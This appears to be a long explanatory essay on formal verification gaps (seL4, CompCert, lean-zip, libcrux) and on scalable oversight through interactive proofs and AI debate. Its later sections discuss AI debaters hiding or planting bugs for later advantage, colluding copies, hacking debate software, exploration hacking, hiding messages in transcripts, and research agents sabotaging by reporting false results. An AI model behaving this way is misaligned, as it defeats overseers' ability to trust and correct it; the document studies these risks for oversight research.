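In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the first assumption for one family of processors by proving that seL4's compiled machine code matches its C code. Another proof, that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another, also assumes that the mathematical description of the processor includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers acknowledge that their description leaves out timing.

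In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that exploited a false assumption about hardware. Most Intel processors of the time briefly carried out forbidden reads before blocking them. The reads left traces in the processor's cache, from which an ordinary program could work out what the kernel's memory contained. No operating system was at fault, but seL4's developers had to add a workaround to their version for Intel processors. A proof based on the assumption that the processor enforces memory permissions is still valid, but its conclusion may not hold on these processors because the assumption is false.

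The article *Isabelle/HOL* reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. They still use tests for the unverified parts and for assumptions that nobody can state formally.

Engineers can turn some assumptions about hardware into theorems by verifying the processor too. *Granite* (2026) describes proofs that a processor's circuit design meets a contract of about 700 lines. The contract covers part of the RISC-V instruction set and states what each instruction computes and what an observer may learn while it runs. If a proof about software uses the same contract, people no longer have to trust the contract, because the hardware proof establishes what the software proof assumes. They still have to trust the descriptions of the memory system and the outside world, and the program that converts the verified design into Verilog, the language from which engineers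 produce chips.

### A verified compiler and three verified distributed systems

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published a test of C compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved in Rocq that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs with only one correct output. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

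"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The mistranslations by CompCert, a partly verified compiler, came from its front end, which had not been verified at the time. Another fault came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and only the assembler's check could reject them.

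Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where the other compilers had many of theirs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time spent testing it.

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy published a similar study in 2017 of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Eleven were in the shim, a thin unverified layer that connects the verified core to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two were in the tools that run the verification. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for bugs there.

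Some of the 16 bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. But Chapar sent its messages in a way that allows duplicates, and a duplicate could break the consistency that the proof was supposed to guarantee. The researchers then built a tool to test the interface between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

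Testers can use both studies to decide where to look for bugs. The studies are also good evidence that the proofs worked, because both groups searched the verified parts hard. They don't show that programmers write the border more carelessly than other code, because if a proof has removed the errors from the core, any that remain must be elsewhere.

### A compression program proved correct in Lean

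In early 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The result is called lean-zip. According to Lean (2026), AI converted the library autonomously and "proved the code correct". The main theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. In April the theorem covered data smaller than one gigabyte, and by June the caller could choose the limit.

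Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so users also depend on lean-zip's other proofs and its tests to show that it handles the zlib format. The theorem also covers decompression only for files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of what happens with other files. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that a Claude agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified, and told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 attack files by hand based on known flaws in zlib. Four inputs crashed the program.

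One fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives. The header of an archive gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing that size with the archive's actual length. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore made it run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program makes the comparison first. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip, so no specification required it to handle false sizes.

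The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, but it calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes but lets the program read up to *n* bytes into them, overwriting the memory after them. This is a heap buffer overflow, a type of bug that attackers often use to take over programs. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a 156-byte archive could trigger it.

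Both attacks start with a false size in an archive's header. A single comparison in lean-zip's unverified parser would have stopped both, but other Lean programs would still have had the runtime bug.

The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean already prevents most memory errors, even in programs with no theorems. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back. Still, neither fault contradicts anything the agents had proved. Whether lean-zip "had a bug" depends on whether one means the verified source code or the program that people run, which is what matters for security.

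### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library from the firm Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards, for agreeing on secret keys and for digital signatures, that are meant to withstand quantum computers. The developers write this code in Rust. A tool called hax translates it into F*, a programming language for proofs, which relies on Z3. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, explained how they proved that their ML-KEM code never stops with a runtime error and computes the right results.

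In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on different computers. The cause was an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that some machines lack. According to an advisory from GitLab, the bug caused incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures until version 0.0.4 fixed it.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), first published on 5 February, listed more faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit counter gave each message under a key a different number. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter returned to zero and the numbers repeated, which can let an attacker read messages. Test builds would have crashed at that point, but the builds people use continued silently. In a different component, a verified decryption routine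 correctly reported an error for a damaged message, but the unverified wrapper around it then crashed. The file already contained code to handle the error correctly, but a programmer had disabled it.

Cryspen replied a week later with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan acknowledged bugs in unverified code but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He said that users also have to trust the Rust compiler, hax, F* and system libraries. He compared libcrux with an older library, HACL*, whose verified source produces 135,000 lines of C alongside about 1,800 lines of unverified stubs, just over 1% of the C code. In nine years, HACL*'s developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the stubs.

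Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reports three errors in libcrux's ML-KEM proofs. The first is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to *d* bits, and the receiver later expands them. The standard's rule for expanding a shortened number *y* is to multiply it by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and dropping the remainder. libcrux's specification departed from the standard by adding 1,664 instead, which is right for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software say the result is wrong for every input at all five sizes they list, but at the largest size, 11 bits, it is wrong for only about 31% of inputs.

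The second error was also in the specification, which added two polynomials that were in different representations. This is like adding a list of a sound's frequencies to a recording of it. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. Somebody had apparently copied it from the one-bit case.

F* would normally reject a false lemma, and it would fail to prove that correct code meets a wrong specification. But the build settings made it accept the proofs in these modules without checking them. Checking was off for the module with the false lemma because its proofs were slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever turned it on. libcrux's documentation still listed the module as verified for correctness.

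Bhargavan's statement can still be true despite these findings if "verified code" means running code whose proofs a tool has checked. The Rust code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong, a false lemma about a function doesn't show that the function is faulty, and nobody had checked the proofs. But under that definition, less of libcrux was verified than its documentation claimed, and Bhargavan had referred users to that documentation to find out what was verified. If "verified code" means everything the documentation lists, including specifications and proofs, then Symbolic Software had found three bugs in it.

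Symbolic Software (2026) later reported an error in the ML-DSA proofs that checking wouldn't necessarily have caught. The specification of a multiplication instruction on Intel-type processors was wrong, and the proofs used it as an axiom.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the full account from Symbolic Software, reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

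Part of the dispute is about conduct, as Symbolic Software accuse Cryspen of blocking their account and merging copies of their fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. The security advisory for libcrux in the GCVE (2026) database, first published on 12 February, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it lists. The technical findings don't depend on either side's conduct, since anyone can check them by comparing the specification with the standard.

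### When the proof is about a translation

Even if F* had checked every proof, the proofs would have been about the F* version of the code rather than the Rust program that runs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five small programs designed to exploit differences between the two versions. F* fully accepted three of them.

One function prepares a secret key for the signature scheme Ed25519, which requires a certain bit of the key to be 0. The program sets the bit to 1, and the next line tells the verifier to assume that it is 0. Rust ignores this assumption, but F* treats it as a fact. Because it contradicts the previous line, F* can then prove any later property of the function, even a false one. The assumption has the same effect as Philipp's "assume (false)", but is less obvious because it looks like a sensible description of what the code should do.

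Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library describes rotation only as an operation that takes and returns a 32-bit number. The program is correct, but F* would also accept rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would make a weak cipher. Ordinary tests with known answers would catch this mistake.

The third concerns integer overflow. When a number grows too large, the F* version of the program stops, as a Rust test build does, but a Rust release build continues with a wrong number. The overflow can happen only if other code calls the routine with inputs that its specification forbids, so a proof covering every caller would prevent it.

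Symbolic Software wrote these programs to expose weaknesses in hax, and the programs don't show that libcrux contains such faults. Symbolic Software says that hax gives real assurance for simple code with bounded loops and precise specifications. But an AI system that keeps submitting variants could come across the same weaknesses, just as it could come across errors in a solver.

### What an AI-written tool needs besides a proof

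In most of these cases, the proved code held up well, and the failures were in a small amount of unproved code next to it. An AI system that writes a whole tool also writes this code, where mistakes and planted faults are most likely to survive.

Developers can extend the proof to cover more of the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's own library at the level of machine code, so an error in the compiler can't invalidate the result. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. There is only about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but the trusted lines are still several times the size of Lean's kernel.

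Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, takes a similar approach. Language models wrote its assembly code and proved in Lean that the code is correct and that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. They also wrote the specifications and the descriptions of six families of processors, which people then reviewed. Its developers claim "complete confidence in the correctness of the assembly", but add that this depends on the specifications and processor descriptions. CompCert's 16-bit mistake was in a processor description.

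*Pre-QED* (2026) reduces the work of writing specifications by taking them from fuzzing programs that open-source libraries already have. The proof covers every input of up to 64 megabytes that such a program could pass to the library, not only those a fuzzer tries. It doesn't cover calls that the fuzzing program never makes. With a method like this, someone could have proved that lean-zip's archive parser never runs out of memory, but only if a fuzzing program called the parser and the specification treated running out of memory as a failure.

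Tests and proofs can each catch bugs that the other misses. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language with a built-in prover. Their version of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM passed every proof check, although it packed two bits into each number at all security levels, which is correct only at the lowest. Tests with known answers for the higher levels exposed the mistake. At Apple, a proof exposed a missing step in an early implementation of the signature scheme ML-DSA, which caused wrong results only in rare cases. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), ordinary tests would probably have missed it.

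Some properties need to be tested in the compiled program, on the machine that will run it. Cryspen checks the Rust source for timing leaks, but a compiler can introduce leaks afterwards, according to its slides for the OpenSSL Conference. The platform-dependent libcrux bug also went undetected because Bhargavan had tested on newer processors that never used the faulty substitute.

Users also need to know which proofs a tool has checked for the version they install. A table maintained by hand can be wrong, as libcrux's was. The build could generate this table instead and fail if it skips a proof, much as Philipp's tool compares his trust manifest with the code.

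The list and the specification both need protection from changes made just so that verification succeeds. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) notes that when existing code fails a new proof, an organisation can fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. It recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code. Review can't guarantee that a specification's assumptions about what to trust are right, but writing a specification forces people to decide early what a program may trust. Writing one for lean-zip's archive parser would have meant deciding whether the parser could trust the size in the header.

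## Interactive proofs and debate

An AI system might claim that lean-zip's archive parser has no harmful flaw, or that a specification for the parser is adequate. Nobody knows what a certificate for either claim would look like, because people have to judge what counts as harmful or adequate. One counterexample, such as a file that crashes the parser, disproves such a claim, but people who find none may have looked in the wrong places. Complexity theory offers two ways to test a claim that comes without a certificate: interactive proofs, in which the user questions the producer, and debates, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

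### Questions in place of a certificate

Nobody has found a short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, which are graphs that no relabelling can turn into each other. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a user can test the claim by asking questions. If the producer claims that graphs G and H aren't isomorphic, each round goes as follows:

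1. The user secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. The user relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the producer.
3. The producer names the graph that the user chose.
4. The user rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round with a new coin toss.

If the claim is true, the relabelled graph matches only one of the two, so a producer with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the claim is false, every relabelling of G is also a relabelling of H, and the user is equally likely to produce it from either. The relabelled graph then contains no information about the coin, so the producer can only guess, however capable it is. It passes each round with probability 1/2, and 20 rounds in a row with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

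Although multiplying probabilities was doubtful for several proof checkers, it is safe here because the user's fresh coin tosses make the rounds independent whatever the producer does. The tosses must stay secret, since a producer that can read the user's random numbers, perhaps because it runs on the same computer, passes every round. The record of the questions is no evidence to anyone else, because anyone can write down 20 coin tosses and 20 matching answers without a producer. Other people would have to question the producer again, whereas they can recheck a certificate years later.

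Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why this isn't enough for overseeing AI systems. The theorem covers questions with an exact mathematical definition, but it fails if answering a question requires human judgements that nobody can express as a formula. They propose making two producers compete.

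A person can still use the basic idea when talking to a single model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which the person accepts a claim only because it passed certain checks, regardless of how persuasive the model sounds. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, the debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes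 only two weeks. The judge hears only the points that the debaters expect to affect the decision, not everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

To see how much a judge could learn this way, suppose the judge is a polynomial-time program *H* that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements.

| What the judge reads | When the answer to *q* is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate from Alice | There is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
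| A statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | There is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ such that … *H* accepts | PSPACE |

Every question in PSPACE has the form in the last row, so Irving and colleagues' theorem follows almost immediately. With a suitable judge, Alice can always win if the answer is "yes", and Bob can if it is "no". Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

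For example, suppose the judge wants to know whether the first player can force a win in a board game, where the obvious certificate is exponentially long. In a debate, Alice and Bob play the game once, with Alice moving first, and the judge checks that they follow the rules and sees who wins. If the first player can force a win, Alice wins by playing perfectly, whatever Bob does; otherwise, Bob can stop her by playing perfectly. The judge therefore learns the answer from one game, but only if both sides play perfectly.

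*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. For any question that debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and list ways people might fall short as judges, such as their tendency to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against inferring from the theorem that people could supervise any model that solves PSPACE problems, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning.

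### A disagreement over 1,048,576 steps

Suppose Alice and Bob have both run a program for 1,048,576 steps. Alice reports that it printed "safe", but Bob reports "unsafe". The judge can carry out one step of the program but can't run all of it.

Both debaters agree on the starting state, meaning the contents of memory and the next instruction. The judge asks each of them for the state halfway through. If they agree on it, their accounts must diverge in the second half, and if they disagree, their accounts diverged in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed part in the same way until a single step remains, say step 700,000, where the debaters agree on the state before the step but disagree about its result.

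| Round | The judge asks for the state after step | Do they agree? | They part ways between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 and 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,288 and 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 and 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 655,360 and 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 699,999 and 700,000 |

Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step. The judge runs step 700,000 from the state both agree on and compares the result with the two reports. A program with a billion steps would need 30 rounds.

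If Bob is honest, he reports the true state every time, so when the search ends, both the agreed state before the disputed step and Bob's report of the state after it are true. Alice can choose where her reports depart from the truth. If she returns to the truth for a while and then departs again, the search may find a later departure instead of the first. But because her final answer is false, she must depart somewhere, and the search always ends at a departure.

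This argument works only if at least one debater is honest and can run the program. If both reports are false but differ, the search exposes a false step by at least one debater, but the other's answer is still wrong. If both debaters give the same false answer, there is no disagreement to search for.

Each step must also have only one correct result. Irving and colleagues point out that if the steps involve chance, a liar can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost never occur together. The judge would find nothing wrong with any single step.

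### A flaw that neither debater can find

The halving search also relies on both debaters being able to work out the state at any step. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people on physics questions in which the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

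They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Bob can run a fast test that proves the number isn't prime without finding a factor. So he knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but he can't say which one without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range in two and he has to guess again. Twenty rounds were enough to catch the liar in the earlier example, but here the chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time after 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

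Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that his primality test is much easier to verify than the absence of factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A dishonest debater could build them by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could ruin them. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small point.

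Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the judge to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not make its conclusion wrong. Later protocols have developed both possibilities.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can go through every step himself.

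Their main theorem for this method covers any question that a program can answer in *T* steps with occasional appeals to human judgement. The debaters' work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, but the judge needs the same number of human judgements whether the program takes a thousand steps or a billion. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

This version needs cross-examination, which lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater. The copies can't communicate with one another, so a liar has trouble keeping its story consistent. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had already introduced cross-examination in *Writeup*. Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving search, and the judge's work grows with the program's memory use.

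Human judgements also vary. In one of their examples, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. The theorem for this case also requires that if every such probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*ε, for some constant *K*. The judge then needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*². The honest side wins at least 60% of the time. At that rate, the majority verdict of 101 debates is wrong about 2% of the time.

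They formalised a version of this theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language, and advise readers unsure about a constant to trust the Lean version over the paper.

The theorems assume that the debaters can accurately predict how a person would answer any question that comes up. They don't cover the case where people consistently answer some questions wrongly. They also require a complete argument that people could check, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. For a large program, Alice would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible objection to every piece of code.

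### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates that explore only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge one directly. Before the first round, Bob also estimates how likely the original claim is to be true, and Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the closer his estimate is to her answer. After that, she earns points only for correctly saying whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low.

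Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by 0.01. So if Alice can't find the flaw in her own argument, she gains almost nothing from these rounds.

Bob could misuse this freedom by doubting every part of a sound argument a little. The protocol therefore works for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong. A small ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

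| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Any one of three safeguards prevents harm, and all three work | 1 |
| Most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do | 4 |
| All 100 parts of a program must be safe, and all are | 100 |

The value for the drug studies comes from the paper, and the others follow from the definition. Harm requires all three safeguards to fail together, so it can't be more likely than the failure of any one of them. The program is unsafe if any of its 100 parts is unsafe, so small doubts about the parts can add up.

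The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument *d* levels deep, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. It also shows that if she answers only a fraction of questions correctly, some strategy for Bob limits her average score to about that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, even when her arguments are unstable. A true claim with no stable argument loses, which is the safe kind of error.

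The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. The construction requires the correct answers, which can take exponential time to compute, so in practice training would have to find Bob some other way. His size includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The original main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the researchers found the error and fixed it in a revised version dated July 2026.

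### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed several of these limits. In its protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can then either pick one subclaim to debate further or show that the conclusion depends too much on a few of them, in which case Alice loses.

Their example is the claim that most published papers support some statistical assumption. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If no more than half do, at least one sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list, so a paper that Bob picks at random from the list is wrongly listed with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one quarter. If Alice instead lists 50 of 99 papers, a single wrong entry would overturn her claim and Bob might have to check all 50, so he objects that her argument is too sensitive.

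Suppose a debate has three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and the sensitivity is 4 at every level. An exhaustive search would cover 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom level. Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, in each debate, so about 300 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does.

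Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people for verdicts. Finding a flaw then takes a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people's judgements relate to one another.

This limit matters for the claim that a tool has no harmful flaw. If Alice divides the tool into parts that must all be safe, ρ equals the number of parts, and the guarantee is no better than that of inspecting parts at random. Bob may still do better if he knows where the bug is. Alice can lower ρ by redesigning the tool so that harm requires several safeguards to fail together, but she then has to show that each safeguard would work without the others. Mathematical subclaims usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for them and using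 prover-estimator debate only for less exact claims.

Other work examines whether the second debater is necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-producer interactive proofs to computations that consult human judgement. According to the paper, one producer is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, or if the answers follow a simple kind of algebraic formula. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a single-producer protocol that returns the producer to an earlier state before each question. Its experiments used only 50 selected images and simple majority votes, which a judge could have estimated by sampling, without a producer.

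*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) argues that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, a single-producer protocol with the same guarantees can replace the debate. Roughly, the judge could itself run the opponent. But the judge would have to know that the opponent is honest, and with AI systems, competition only gives the opponent a reason to be.

### Debating a tool

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a debate about a change to a large program. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function and defends its result, and Bob answers that a library function used in one step behaves differently than she assumed. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation is for another version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

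Such debates are easiest to judge if Bob earns credit only for a demonstrable bug, meaning an input that anyone can run the program on to see it fail. The 156-byte archive that crashed lean-zip would qualify. To show a flaw in a specification, Bob could submit a program that meets it but does something clearly harmful. A demonstration is a certificate, so the judge doesn't have to trust Bob when he succeeds. When Bob finds nothing, the judge's confidence depends on how hard and how well Bob searched.

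Suppose Alice offers a program that carries out single steps of other programs, Bob finds no bug in it, and the judge accepts it. In later debates, the judge uses this program to check the last step of the halving search. The judge can settle questions that would otherwise take too long, but the program becomes part of the trusted computing base of every debate in which the judge uses it.

If both debaters missed a bug that affects one rare instruction, honest mistakes will seldom trigger it. But a dishonest debater who later discovers the bug can trigger it on purpose by making a false claim about a step that uses that instruction. The search then leads to that step, and the faulty tool confirms the false claim.

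Whether a later debater reveals the bug depends on what it would gain.

| Situation in the later debate | Who has a reason to reveal the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug would make an honest debater lose, and that debater knows about it | The honest debater |
| Only the liar knows about the bug | Nobody |
| The bug doesn't affect the verdict | Nobody, unless the judge pays for bugs separately |
| Both debaters gain from keeping the bug secret | Nobody |

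In a zero-sum debate, a bug in the judge's tools that changes the verdict always makes one debater lose. That debater has a reason to expose the bug, but must know about it and be able to demonstrate it without relying on the faulty tool. The rules must also allow challenges to tools that the judge has already accepted, because otherwise an honest debater who knows about the bug gains nothing by mentioning it. A successful challenge corrects only the current debate, so the judge also needs a record of which earlier verdicts relied on the tool.

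A debater that plays many debates might hide a bug so that it can exploit it later. If each use of the bug would win it one extra debate, and there is a 10% chance per debate that somebody else reveals the bug, the debater can expect about ten extra wins from staying silent. A reward worth five wins therefore won't persuade it to report the bug. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates doesn't change optimal play, because each debate is still a contest with a winner and a loser. But that doesn't give anyone a reason to report a bug that is irrelevant to the current debate. Irving and colleagues also suggest using a different agent for each turn, so that a later agent has no reason to defend an earlier one's mistake. A judge could apply the same idea to tools by letting agents challenge a tool if they earned nothing from its acceptance.

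Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is much stronger. If Alice plants a bug, Bob may then recognize it, particularly if he can read her internal activations, as they also propose. But two copies of one model tend to miss the same bugs, and they may cooperate. Irving and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system could hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. They also describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to point out flaws, until one starts lying again and wins. Planting known bugs from time to time, as Philipp did, would show whether Bob can still find them.

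Even debaters that make only honest moves can pursue other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that they may disclose information through the transcript. A critic could report a real bug but choose the wording or test input to pass a message to another system.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate. The argument has four main claims:

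1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest during use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only if their assumptions hold for real models and judges. The first claim can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a behaviour so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater that never reports a certain kind of bug is never rewarded for reporting it, so it doesn't learn to. A post about *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore calls for guarantees that training explores such behaviour. According to the post, if the reward signal is mostly trustworthy, these guarantees are enough without anyone looking for scheming directly.

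The fourth claim is the hardest to meet for a tool in a trusted computing base, because by definition the tool's failure can break the system's guarantees. An agent that is honest 99% of the time may be acceptable if people can discard its occasional false result. But if many systems rely on one of its tools and that tool has a hidden fault, they all inherit the fault, and training the agent further doesn't repair the copies already in use. The sketch therefore supports using debate to choose among sandboxed tools better than it supports admitting a tool to the base because of a debate alone.

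## Experiments with debate and AI critics

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters and judges, whereas experiments use language models as debaters and people or weaker models as judges. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent helped. But they might have done just as well without any AI system, so the better experiments also test judges answering alone.

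The results also depend on whether the judge lacks information or ability. In some experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. In others, the judge sees everything but can't work out the answer. Someone reviewing an AI system's program is usually in the second position, because they can read the whole program but don't know where the fault is.

### Judges who haven't seen the text

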